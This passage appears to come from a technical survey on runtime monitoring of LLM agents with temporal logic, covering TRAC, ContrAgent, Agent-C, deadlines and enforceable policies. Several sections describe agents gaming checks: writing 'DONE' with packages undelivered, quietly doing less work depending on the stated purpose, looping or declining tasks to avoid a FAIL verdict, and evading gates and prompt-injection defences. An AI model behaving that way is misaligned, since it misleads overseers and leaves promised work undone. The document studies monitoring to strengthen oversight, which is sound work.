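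Amjad and colleagues proved that progression gives exactly the LTL₃ verdict after every finite record, provided the simplifier recognizes every formula that is always true or always false. Such a simplifier can translate the formula and its negation into Büchi automata and check whether either accepts nothing, but this is slow. With a weaker simplifier, the definite verdicts are still correct, but some arrive late or not at all. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this gap in TRAC and cite an earlier judgment that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. Simplification also helps keep the formula small, though the formula can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

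Amjad and colleagues also solved a problem about how LTL₃ verdicts combine. Before the first step, F done and F ¬done are both undecided, but "F done ∨ F ¬done" is already certain, because every step either contains done or doesn't. "F done ∨ F req" also has two undecided parts, but is itself undecided. So the verdicts on the parts of an "or" don't always determine the verdict on the whole, and Bauer and colleagues had concluded that LTL₃ could not be defined by building up from a formula's parts.

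Amjad and colleagues solve this by giving each formula two sets of records instead of one verdict. One set contains the records that settle the formula as true, and the other contains those that settle it as false. To find the records that settle "φ or ψ" as true, they combine the records that settle φ as true with those that settle ψ as true, then add every record whose continuations must all eventually reach a record in this union. In the first example, every one-step record is in the union, so they add the empty record, and the formula is true from the start. In the second, a run of idle steps never reaches a record in the union, so they don't add the empty record.

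### Which rules a monitor can settle

In the literature, a finite record is good if it guarantees that a rule is satisfied, bad if it guarantees that the rule is violated, and ugly if no finite continuation is good or bad. A rule is monitorable, in the usual sense, if it has no ugly records. For G(req → F done) and GF done, every record is ugly, including the empty one.

GF done, which requires the agent to finish tasks infinitely often, is an especially bad case for monitoring. "The agent finishes at least i tasks" is monitorable for every number i, because finishing i more tasks is always enough to confirm it. Requiring this for all i gives GF done. Amjad and colleagues use this family to show that an infinite conjunction of monitorable properties need not be monitorable. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* cites a stronger result, that "infinitely often" is not even a union of countably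 many monitorable properties.

Researchers have used "monitorable" in several senses, which Amjad and colleagues arrange in a hierarchy. Three of these senses give different answers for the running example, where del again means that the agent deletes the backup:

| Rule | Weak: some record settles it | Usual: no record is ugly | Strong: every run eventually settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X done | yes | yes | yes |
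| G ¬del | yes | yes | no |
| X done ∨ GF done | yes | no | no |
| G ¬del ∧ G(req → F done) | yes | yes | no |
| G(req → F done) | no | no | no |

In the fourth row, adding "never delete the backup" to an unmonitorable rule makes it monitorable, because the agent could always delete the backup at the next step, which would show that the combined rule is broken. The monitor for this rule only waits for a deletion. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* shows that, in general, a property is monitorable if some finite pattern settles it wherever the pattern appears, and notes that a monitor which only looks for this pattern may be almost useless. An operator who learns that a long combined rule is monitorable has therefore learned little about its "eventually" parts. Checking each part separately avoids this problem.

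*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. A rule is violation-monitorable if some monitor detects every violation and raises no false alarms, and satisfaction-monitorable if some monitor does the same for satisfaction. The combined rule meets neither condition.

For a version of LTL with time limits, they also give a test that needs only the text of the formula. To apply it, one rewrites F and G using "until" and "not", then counts the negations around each "until" that has no time limit. If every count is odd, the rule is violation-monitorable, and if every count is even, it is satisfaction-monitorable. In G(req → F done), the "until" from G has an odd count and the one from F has an even count, so the test guarantees neither. If the agent must finish within five time units, the "until" from F has a limit and is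 excluded. The remaining "until", from G, has an odd count, so a monitor can detect every violation.

### What it costs to find out

A company with many rules may want to know in advance which of them can ever produce a verdict. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* describes one method, which builds the whole monitor. It constructs Büchi automata for the rule and its negation, makes them deterministic, and combines them into a machine that labels each state with one of the three verdicts. The rule is unmonitorable if some reachable "not yet" state has no path to a definite verdict. But each automaton can be exponentially larger than the rule's formula, and making it deterministic can cause a second exponential increase in size.

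Answering the question without building the monitor takes less memory. For a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* sketches a procedure that considers each set of states the automaton could be in after some finite record, one set at a time. For each set, it guesses a continuation and checks whether the automaton then accepts every run or none. The procedure never stores the full list of sets, so polynomial memory is enough.

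The cost depends on how the rule is written:

| Rule given as | Is it a liveness property? | Is it monitorable? |
|---|---|---|
| A deterministic Büchi automaton | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| A nondeterministic Büchi automaton | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| An LTL formula | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE |

EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the input. The problem can be harder for formulas than for automata because a short formula may need an exponentially larger automaton. The last entry is a range because the exact complexity is unknown. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* announced in 2010 that the problem for formulas is PSPACE-complete, but *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* described it as wide open in 2015, and Bollig still gives the same range in 2026. The 2010 paper also repeated a common belief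 that deciding liveness is PSPACE-complete for formulas, which the 2015 paper refuted.

These are worst cases for a check that runs once, before monitoring starts. The check is easy for short rules like the invoice rule.

### Auditing logs from three text environments

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on logs from language-model agents in three simulated environments. In Trucks, a logistics problem from a planning competition, an agent had to deliver 20 packages with one truck under 27 rules. In TextWorld, a text adventure, it cooked a meal under four rules. In ScienceWorld, it used a thermometer to take a measurement under five rules. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them.

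The experiment compared two ways of finding the violations. In one, a language model labeled the facts at each step and TRAC used those labels to find the violations. In the other, a language model acted as the judge: it read the log and the rules in plain English and listed the violations itself. Some judges also received worked examples, and some of those were given the correct facts for every step. Alamdari and colleagues scored each method by its F1, averaged over 40 runs. F1 combines the share of reported verdicts that are right with the share of true verdicts that the method finds.

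TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model as the labeler, it beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct facts didn't reliably help, which suggests that their errors came more from tracking order and timing than from recognizing events. The models listed in the appendix all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better as judges.

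The answer key also favors TRAC. Alamdari and colleagues produced it by running TRAC with perfect labels, so TRAC loses points for labeling errors but not for flaws in its formulas or algorithm. The version they used, TRAC_R, restarts a rule after each definite verdict so that it can detect further violations. The results can differ from an ordinary reading of the rule. For example, suppose the rule is "load package 1 at most once" and the fact "load" holds only at the moment of loading. If the agent loads the package three times, TRAC_R reports the second load and restarts the rule, so the third load counts as the first. A judge that flags both the second and third loads would lose points for the third, even though it also breaks the rule as ordinarily read.

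None of the rules in these audits contains an "eventually" without a deadline, which is a more serious limitation here. "Package 2 should be delivered before package 1" forbids one order of delivery but doesn't require delivering anything. The rule closest to a promise, from TextWorld, requires an agent that takes the knife to chop, slice or dice something within four steps. Because it has a deadline, it is a safety property. An agent could drive its truck back and forth forever without breaking any of the 27 Trucks rules. Delivering the packages was the agent's goal, but TRAC didn't check it as a rule.

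### How "eventually" counts when a log ends

A second set of experiments, which tested language models alone, does use "eventually" without a deadline. Each step of an artificial log described a random animal, shape, color and number. The model read the whole log and answered "valid" or "invalid". The simple rule, F(A ∧ X F B), required A to happen at some point and B at some later point. The gap between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps.

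On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at gaps of about 10 steps and dropped to nearly random guessing, while the strongest models remained accurate. On a more complex rule with 16 alternative sequences of events, the strongest models also got worse as the gaps grew. Accuracy fell as the number of rules to check at once rose from 1 to 20, and as each step described more objects. Another test used logs of 200 steps and included the request-response pattern "whenever a triangle appears, something blue must appear at that step or later".

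The appendices don't specify how to treat an event that hasn't happened by the end of a log. But the model had only two options, and half the logs counted as not satisfying the rule. This implies that the end of the log was a deadline and that an event missing by then counted as a failure.

TRAC's own definition gives a different verdict, "not yet", if B hasn't happened by the last step, because B could still come next. Alamdari and colleagues didn't run TRAC on these logs, reasoning that with correct labels "it makes no mistakes". But TRAC could return "invalid" only with an extra convention for the end of a log. It would need this convention for the half of the logs that fail the simple rule, and for every log under the triangle rule. A natural convention is that a log fails if the leftover formula still contains an unmet obligation. ContrAgent's finite-trace contracts, for instance, evaluate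 obligations when the run ends.

A related proposal, RV-LTL, replaces "not yet" with a provisional verdict, computed as if the log had ended at that point. Amjad and colleagues object that the result can depend on an arbitrary moment. If an agent finishes a task at every second step, GF done is provisionally true after each step with done and provisionally false after the others. For G(req → F done), the provisional verdict is useful because it shows whether a task is open, but it is false at almost every moment for a busy agent that takes on new work before finishing the old.

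### Stepping in before a violation

An extended version, TRAC_P+I, tries to prevent violations. At each step, it samples several possible continuations from the agent's model, three steps long in the experiments, and runs the monitor on each. The share of continuations that contain a violation is its estimate of the risk. If the risk passes a threshold, TRAC_P+I intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate outputs and uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
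- It adds the leftover formula to the prompt, in plain language, and tells the model to comply.
- It replaces the output with one from a copy of the model whose prompt contains the rules but not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations, and the agents' task rewards did not fall significantly.

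This forecast can't help with the invoice rule. The verdict is "not yet" on every continuation, so the estimated risk is always zero, even for an agent that has stopped working. If the operator adds a deadline of 100 steps, a three-step forecast can show a violation only in the last few steps before the deadline, which is too late if the job needs another 20 steps. A longer forecast requires more sampling and may be less realistic, because the sampled continuations include no new input after the first step. For example, an agent waiting for a reply from a bank would never receive one in the forecast.

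A simpler approach would be to watch the leftover formula. Whenever it contains F done, the operator could remind the agent that a payment is outstanding, and do so more insistently as time passes. The experiments didn't test this, but TRAC already computes everything the reminders would need.

### When the labels are wrong

TRAC comes with a soundness theorem: if it reports "violated", no continuation can satisfy the rule, and if it reports "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. The theorem assumes a perfect labeling function, one that never assigns a wrong fact and never misses a relevant one. Bollig lists complete observation among the standard assumptions of classical runtime verification. That is reasonable when a program emits its own events, but a language model reading text will make mistakes. (Monitors for hidden Markov chains drop this assumption too, but they need a model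 of the system.)

In the experiments, labeling accuracy was 98 to 99 percent in ScienceWorld and 87 to 99 percent in TextWorld, but only 77 to 79 percent in Trucks. A larger model hardly helped in Trucks, where the smallest labeler scored 77 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.

For G(req → F done), the kind of labeling error matters more than the overall error rate. If the labeler misses a req, the monitor never tracks the task. If it adds a false one, the monitor waits for work nobody requested. If it misses a done, the task appears open until the next done. The worst error is a false done, because it clears a task that the agent has abandoned.

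Suppose an agent has stalled and the labeler wrongly reports done at 1 percent of idle steps, independently each time. The chance that at least one false report clears the abandoned task within 500 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If the run goes on forever, the labeler reports infinitely many false dones with probability one, so the two-state automaton accepts the run even though the agent does nothing. Missed dones do much less damage. If an agent keeps finishing tasks and the labeler misses 20 percent of them, it still reports infinitely many, and the automaton correctly accepts. Real labeling errors are probably not independent, since a model that misreads one idle step may misread the next one in the same way. But if the labeler keeps reporting false dones forever, however rarely, the automaton still accepts the stalled run.

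Giving each task its own req and done facts fixes the two-state automaton's counting problem but makes a missed done more serious. Each task now has only one done, so if the labeler misses it, no later done will clear the task, and the monitor will show finished work as outstanding. The operator has to choose between a strict labeler that leaves finished tasks open and a lenient one that closes abandoned tasks. The strict labeler is safer for a monitor meant to catch unfinished work, because a person can check a list of tasks that appear open but won't look at one that has disappeared from the list.

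### When the agent reports work it hasn't done

Even an accurate labeler can mislead if "done" is poorly defined. In the Trucks intervention experiment, the prompt told the agent to output the word "DONE" once it had delivered all the packages. The simulator separately recorded and rewarded each delivery. A labeling function could use either source. If it uses the agent's output, an agent can satisfy the rule by writing "DONE" with the packages still in the truck, even though the labeler has read the text correctly.

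Most office work has no simulator to consult, and poor work can be harder to spot than missing work. Suppose an agent gets the same coding task in two runs, each with a different stated purpose. It submits something both times, but in one run it does less of the work without saying so.

If done means "the agent has submitted its work", a monitor for G(req → F done) would treat the two runs alike. If done means "the code passes every test", the monitor would at least show that the weaker run left the task unfinished, but not that the agent did less because of the stated purpose. Showing that requires comparing the runs, and an LTL rule applies to one run at a time. Bollig's notes mention hyperproperties, which relate several runs to one another. A requirement like "the agent works equally hard whatever the stated purpose" would have to be a hyperproperty.

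For a single task, the best protection is to base "done" on something the agent doesn't control. A payment can count as done when it appears in the bank's records, and a bug fix when it passes tests that the agent can't edit. Alamdari and colleagues allow for such checks by including unit tests and human feedback among the possible labeling functions. A fix can pass every test and still be wrong, but an agent can't satisfy these checks just by announcing that it has finished.

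## Judging the obligation when the run ends: ContrAgent's finite-trace contracts

Even with perfect labels, TRAC never reaches a verdict on G(req → F done). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gets a verdict by assuming that every run ends. Its system, ContrAgent, treats an agent's work as a session and evaluates any obligations still open when the session closes.

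ContrAgent reads the agent's tool calls. Each call counts as one step, and the tool's reply is added to the record of that step rather than counted as a new one. Fixed tests turn the record into facts about which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a pattern, and how many calls it has made so far. ContrAgent doesn't use a language model for labeling, so it mostly avoids the labeling errors that affect TRAC. However, its rules can only cover what appears in tool calls and similar records. A rule can define done as "the agent called the payment tool and the reply contained a success code", but not as "the agent wrote a helpful report".

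### "Eventually" on a run that ends

ContrAgent's rules use LTL on finite traces (LTL_f), which has the same operators as LTL but evaluates them on a finite run. F φ means that φ holds at this step or a later one in the run. G φ means that φ holds from this step through the last. X φ requires a next step, so it is false at the last step whatever φ is.

Under this reading, G(req → F done) holds if no unanswered req remains at the end. The run req, done, idle satisfies it, but req, done, req does not. The meaning of GF done changes much more. At the last step, F done can only be true if done holds at that step, so GF done holds exactly when done holds at the last step. An assistant that finishes a thousand tasks and then makes one closing call to save its notes would violate GF done. FG done, which on infinite runs means "done at every step from some point on", is equivalent to GF done in LTL_f.

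Finite traces make the automata simpler. Every LTL_f formula has a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts a run if it is in an accepting state when the run ends. For G(req → F done), this is the familiar two-state machine with "clear" as its accepting state. The same machine with "owed" as its accepting state recognizes stalling, a property that no deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes.

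### Four verdicts and three contract values

While a session is still running, each formula has one of four verdicts. It is permanently true if every finite extension of the record satisfies it, and permanently false if every extension violates it. Otherwise it is currently true or currently false, depending on whether the record would satisfy it if the session ended now. Here is a session in which an agent accepts a task, finishes it, accepts another and then deletes the backup:

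| Step | G ¬del | F done | G(req → F done) |
|---|---|---|---|
| req | currently true | currently false | currently false |
| done | currently true | permanently true | currently true |
| req | currently true | permanently true | currently false |
| del | permanently false | permanently true | currently false |

The last column switches back and forth and never becomes permanent. TRAC would report "not yet" in all four rows of that column. The column's extra information is the same as in RV-LTL's provisional verdicts, which Amjad and colleagues criticized for depending on an arbitrary moment. That criticism is much weaker at the end of a session, if the session has really ended.

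A ContrAgent contract consists of two formulas, an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. The contract is IDLE if the assumption is permanently false. It is FAIL if the guarantee is permanently false and the assumption isn't. Otherwise it is ACTIVE.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a guarantee G(trig → F resp) and an assumption that is always true. After a trigger with no response, the guarantee is currently false, so the contract is ACTIVE. It is still ACTIVE a hundred steps later if no response has come. If the session then ends, the current verdict becomes final and the contract becomes FAIL. If the response had come, the contract would have ended as ACTIVE, because there is no separate value for success. The label ACTIVE doesn't show whether a response is still due, so an operator has to check the guarantee's current verdict to find out.

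### Why the gate lets every delay through

ContrAgent can check a recorded session afterwards (offline) or check each proposed call before it runs (online). The online gate blocks a call if it would make any contract stop being ACTIVE. A response guarantee can't become permanently false during a session, so it never causes the gate to block a call. If an agent accepts a refund request and then searches the product catalog 10,000 times, the gate allows every search.

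At the end of the session, ContrAgent sends the agent a message for each guarantee still pending, asking it to perform the missing action. If the agent ignores the message, the contract becomes FAIL. This reminder adds little overhead, but it comes only when the agent is about to stop. The gate can do more when the guarantee is G(trig → X tool), which requires a certain tool call as the next action after the trigger, because it can reject any other call at that point.

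Xiao and colleagues prove that the two ways of checking agree if the assumption holds on the complete session and the guarantee is a safety property. The contract then ends in FAIL exactly when it was already FAIL at some earlier point. A violated safety guarantee has, by definition, a prefix at which it became permanently false, and the online check returns FAIL there. Conversely, a guarantee that is permanently false stays false to the end. The first direction does not hold for G(trig → F resp), because a session consisting of a single trigger violates the guarantee, but none of its prefixes makes the violation permanent.

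The next-action guarantee also falls outside the proposition. If the trigger is the last action of the session, X tool is false because there is no next step, although one more call could have made it true. The session then fails even though there was no call for the gate to block. On infinite runs the same formula is a safety property, because there is always a next step.

"Eventually" causes a different problem in an assumption. Suppose a contract assumes F ok, meaning that the payment service eventually reports success, and guarantees that the agent pays every invoice. The service can report success only if the agent calls it. If the agent never tries to pay, the assumption is false and the contract ends as IDLE, a verdict that attributes the failure to the environment. "The service never returns an error" is a safer assumption, because only an error can make it false.

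### Results on four benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues tested the live gate on SOPBench, where customer-service agents must follow a written procedure in seven domains such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks are permitted and others forbidden. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
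| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

ContrAgent's advantage over prompting grows with the length of the procedure. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18 percent of the permitted tasks, while the agent using ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent of forbidden tasks, but completion fell from 90 to 68 percent, since the gate doesn't make an agent better at the tasks it is allowed to do.

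The other three benchmarks used recorded runs. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads. On GPT-4o's runs, ContrAgent would have cut the attack success rate from 47.7 to 11.1 percent, while lowering the completion rate for ordinary tasks only from 72.6 to 71.8 percent. But a replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to being blocked. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records labeled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent scored an F1 of 91.8 percent, compared with 74.4 for GPT-4o as the judge and about 89 for people.

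τ²-bench scores customer-service agents on the final state of a database. Claude 3.7 reached the right state on all four attempts for 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the domain. For not a single task did it do so without breaking a rule on any attempt. One rule accounts for much of this: all three policies forbid sending text and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude did that in nearly every run. Without that rule, the figures rise to 59, 26 and 19 percent.

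These are good results for rules about order, permission and amount, but much weaker evidence about whether agents finish. None of the scores separately measures a guarantee of the form G(trig → F resp). The four patterns that Xiao and colleagues use to demonstrate ContrAgent's temporal rules are all safety properties, such as "refund only after a policy check" and "at most two transfers".

In the healthcare domain of SOPBench, completion dropped from 90 to 83 percent because the agent didn't retry after receiving the message explaining a block, though it was free to. An agent might also fail to act on a reminder at the end of a session. Most of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only distracted the agent from its work. If an agent has promised to finish something, distracting it is enough for an attack to succeed, and the gate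 doesn't stop this because every call looks ordinary.

### How Agent-C handles order and endings

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter gate called Agent-C. Its rules use operators such as Before and After. Before(read, open) means that the agent must open a file before reading it, and After(open, close) means that it must close the file at some point after opening it. For each proposed call, Agent-C translates the rules and the run so far into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether some continuation ends properly and satisfies all the rules. If none does, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

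This works well for Before. If the agent proposes a read with no earlier open, no later action can fix that, so the solver rejects the call. With After, the solver can always find a possible continuation that includes a close, so the agent can do anything else first, indefinitely.

Agent-C considers all the rules together, so it catches one kind of failure that ContrAgent misses. Suppose the agent must finish every accepted task and may not finish anything after logging out. An agent with an open task proposes to log out. Logging out doesn't permanently break either rule on its own, so ContrAgent, which checks each contract separately, allows the call. Agent-C's solver finds no continuation that satisfies both rules and rejects the call. Behavioral programs can reach the same kind of dead end when they pick events one step at a time.

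The model ends an Agent-C session by replying with text and no tool call. Agent-C then uses the solver to check whether the session may end there. If it may, the user gets the reply and the session counts as safely ended. If a required call is still missing, the session ends with an error and Agent-C withholds the reply. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends safely complies with the rules. The theorem doesn't cover sessions that end in an error or don't end. If the model can't produce an acceptable call within its retry budget, Agent-C records an error and lets the model continue, and the published rules set no limit on how often this may happen.

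On the retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed within the rules from 76.5 to 80.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.5 to 53.3 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. This measure gives an unrestricted agent no credit for a task it completed by breaking a rule, which may explain part of the gain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a τ-bench experiment in which blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions produced much worse results. In most settings, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey rates the certainty of most such findings as very low, since each rests on one or two studies. Agent-C may have done better because it has the model produce a permitted alternative, while a bare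 refusal leaves the agent to choose another action on its own.

### Who ends the session

Agent-C's rules require every run to contain an end event. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence and judge it with LTL_f. Both exclude runs in which the agent never stops, which is one of the failures a liveness requirement should catch.

An agent that is stuck, or trying to avoid a FAIL, can keep making harmless calls, and the contract stays ACTIVE for as long as the session lasts. The agent can also end the session early, which gives it a FAIL for any open task but not for tasks it hasn't yet accepted. If req means "the agent called the tool that accepts a task", an agent can avoid a FAIL by never calling that tool. Basing req on the user's message prevents this.

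A user may also end a session by closing the window halfway through a job, or the surrounding software may end it when the agent hits a spending limit. The final verdict is FAIL in each case, so an operator who wants to blame the right party must record who ended the session.

Some agents have no natural end, such as one that watches an inbox and pays invoices as they arrive. The operator could start a new session every midnight, but an invoice that arrives at 11:55 p.m. would then count as a failure even if the agent pays it ten minutes later. The next day's monitor would also start with no open obligations, so it wouldn't detect that the agent forgot that invoice. Carrying the open obligation over midnight solves both problems, but then the end of a session no longer forces a verdict, and the run is effectively infinite again. Giving each task its own session doesn't help if the session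 closes only when the task is done, because a stalled task would never get a verdict.

### Agents that loop and agents that stop early

Both ways of going wrong are common in practice. Cemri, Pan and coauthors (2025) sorted the failures of several multi-agent systems into 14 types, a classification called MAST. Repeating steps already taken made up 15.7 percent of the failures, not recognizing when to stop 12.4 percent, and stopping too early 6.2 percent, about a third in total. In ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, one agent ended a conversation without its partner's consent. These systems ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the proportions may have changed since.

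Recent papers still report agents that stop early or get stuck in loops. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) covers teams in which each agent has private information. One of its failure types is "filing with a request outstanding", which it matches to early stopping in MAST. In the terms used here, the session ends in the "owed" state. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalog of 63 incidents from deployed agents, including runaway loops and unlimited retries.

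Early stopping is the easier of the two to catch with a finite-trace contract. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often complete without any hard error signal. Checking only for crashes would miss these runs, but an operator could list the obligations still open at the end whether or not the run crashed.

Loops are harder to recognize because agents also repeat steps when they are working normally. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) tested agents that investigate technical problems and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 percent of its successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones. A rule that stopped the agent at its first repeated step would have interrupted a larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

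ContrAgent can also count total calls, consecutive calls to one tool, tokens used and levels of delegation. A limit on delegation depth would stop the endless handoff between agents A and B that Allegrini and colleagues describe, and the gate can enforce this limit because it is a safety property. A limit on total calls also stops an agent from putting off the final verdict forever, if the surrounding software closes the session when the agent reaches the limit.

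### An automaton with a deadline

A deadline for each task is more precise than a limit on the whole session. Take "every accepted task gets finished at the same step or within the next three". Its automaton replaces the owed state with a countdown:

| Current state | Step with done | Step with req only | Idle step |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 3 left | clear |
| 3 left | clear | 2 left | 2 left |
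| 2 left | clear | 1 left | 1 left |
| 1 left | clear | missed | missed |
| missed | missed | missed | missed |

A new req doesn't restart the countdown, because the oldest open task has the earliest deadline. As before, one done clears every open task. A deadline of k steps takes k + 2 states.

On infinite runs this is a safety property, and every state except "missed" is accepting. On finite runs, the three countdown states can be treated as accepting or not. If they are accepting, an agent can accept a task, end the session at once and pass. If only "clear" is accepting, that agent fails, but the requirement is no longer a safety property in the sense of ContrAgent's proposition, since a session can fail before the deadline. The second choice seems better for an agent that ends its own sessions. It requires both the gate, to catch missed deadlines, and a separate check when the session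 ends.

The gate can now act, but only in the state "1 left", where it rejects every call that isn't done. Two things can go wrong here. The job may need more work, in which case the gate blocks exactly the calls that would complete it, and the agent may call done with the work half finished just to satisfy the rule. Or the agent may keep proposing calls that the gate rejects. ContrAgent removes rejected calls from the record, so they don't count as steps, the countdown stays at 1, and the deadline never passes. (The next section takes up what a gate can achieve by blocking and what it can't.)

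A deadline in minutes can catch an agent that goes silent only if the surrounding software adds a regular clock tick as an event. ContrAgent's implementation can test how much time has passed since an event, although its formal model leaves time out. But it evaluates its tests only when an event occurs, so without the tick a silent agent would never trigger this one.

Such deadlines are also hard to test on existing logs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined recorded runs from three benchmarks, including AgentDojo and R-Judge, and found that the logs never include timestamps and rarely include approvals. Because approvals were missing from the AgentDojo logs, the rule "no risky action without earlier approval" flagged every risky action there, and their rules fired on 29.3 percent of harmless GPT-4o runs. The researchers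 propose a standard log format with twelve fields.

### When the deadline is wrong

The agent from the first section has a 1 percent chance of finishing its open task at each step. It almost surely finishes every task, but about 37 percent of them would miss a 100-step limit. If tasks keep arriving forever, the agent will almost surely miss any fixed deadline at some point. A longer limit reduces these false alarms, but it also lets a stalled agent run longer before anyone notices.

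Fixed limits also become outdated as models complete longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) reported that the trend since 2019 had a doubling time of 196 days, or growth by a factor of about 3.6 a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also found that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

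As time horizons grow, people will give agents longer jobs, and a step limit that was generous in January may cut off ordinary work by December. Calculating the limit directly from the horizon would still be a mistake. A time horizon isn't a number of steps, and a better model may need fewer steps for the same job. The horizon estimates could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These findings support reviewing limits every few months and setting them from the agent's own record on similar tasks.

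### Promptness: some bound, but an unknown one

*From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2007) adds to LTL the operator "prompt eventually" (F_p in formulas), which is useful for requiring a deadline without having to choose it. A system satisfies G(req → F_p done) if there is some number k such that, on every run, a done follows each req within k steps. Nobody has to know k, but the same k must work for all tasks on all runs.

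The agent from the first section, whose delays keep doubling, satisfies G(req → F done) but fails the prompt version, because its delays eventually exceed any fixed bound k.

No Büchi automaton can express promptness for single runs. Suppose one accepted exactly the runs with bounded delays. Then, since ω-regular properties are closed under complement and intersection, another would accept exactly the runs that finish every task but have unbounded delays. This second automaton accepts the doubling run. Any Büchi automaton that accepts a run also accepts one made of a finite beginning and a loop repeated forever, because it can keep going round a cycle through an accepting state. Every task on such a run of the second automaton gets finished, so none waits longer than the beginning plus one lap of the loop. The run's delays are therefore bounded, which contradicts its acceptance by the second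 automaton.

Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi got around this for finite-state systems by coloring the run in alternating blocks and requiring each `done` to arrive before the color changes twice. Ordinary LTL can express that condition, so existing methods can check it.

For some systems, a guarantee of finishing also guarantees promptness. If a system has n states and every run finishes every task, no task can wait more than n steps. A longer wait would revisit a state before the task was done, and the system could repeat that loop forever. The argument fails if the guarantee depends on an assumption such as "the bank always replies eventually", because the bank may take longer each time. It also fails for the agent with the 1 percent chance, which has runs that never finish, even though their probability is zero. For a language-model agent, n would be so large that the bound has no practical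 value.

Promptness doesn't help a monitor reach a verdict. Every finite record has a longest delay, so it is compatible with some bound, but the next task could still exceed any bound the operator had in mind. For one finite session, promptness adds nothing to LTL_f, because the session's length is already a bound. It does add information across many sessions, where a single bound k has to cover them all.

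An operator can still use the idea with a limit that adjusts itself. The limit starts at 100 steps, and each time a task exceeds it, an alarm goes off and the limit doubles. If no task ever takes more than 1,500 steps, there will be at most four alarms, because the fourth raises the limit to 1,600. If the delays grow without bound, or the agent abandons a task while the clock keeps running, the alarms never stop, though they come further and further apart.

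## Halting and editing an agent's actions: security automata and edit automata

ContrAgent's gate allows every delay because no single call can permanently break a response guarantee. A better gate of the same kind would have the same problem. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a mechanism that watches a program and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties.

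### Why halting enforces only safety

The result covers any mechanism that checks each step of a running program just before it happens and stops the program if the step would break a rule. Firewalls and file access controls in operating systems work this way. The mechanism's decision can depend on the steps so far, but not on what the program will do next or what it might have done instead. Because a program may stop, the rule must also define which finite runs are valid. Under the rule "every accepted task gets finished", a finite run is valid if no task is open when it ends, as in a ContrAgent session.

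The argument has three steps:

1. The rule must judge each run on its own, because the mechanism sees only one run. This excludes rules about information flow. Whether an outsider can deduce a secret from a program's output depends on what the program would have output in other runs.
2. If a finite run is invalid, all its continuations must be invalid too. The program might stop at any moment, so the mechanism has to prevent the invalid finite run, and this also prevents every longer run that begins with it.
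3. Every invalid run must become invalid after finitely many steps, because the mechanism can't wait forever before it steps in.

It follows that every violation shows up in some finite prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

G(req → F done) fails at step 2 because the finite run "req" is invalid but "req, done" is valid. If the gate lets the req through and the agent then stops, a task stays open. If the gate blocks the req, it also prevents the run in which the agent would have finished. Halting the agent later doesn't help. While a task is open, the agent might still finish it, and halting makes the failure permanent. Halting when no task is open is harmless but prevents nothing.

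A gate can instead enforce a stronger rule, such as "never accept a task." This is a safety property, and an agent that obeys it never leaves a task unfinished. Schneider points out that enforcing a stronger rule also enforces the weaker one, but may forbid good runs. This rule forbids every run in which the agent accepts a task and finishes it.

In one of Schneider's examples, a seller must provide a service once a customer has paid. A gate can block everything else the seller tries to do after the payment, but the seller can still do nothing and keep the money. The countdown automaton from the previous section has the same weakness, because an agent that can't produce a done gets stuck with one step left, without ever breaking the rule or finishing.

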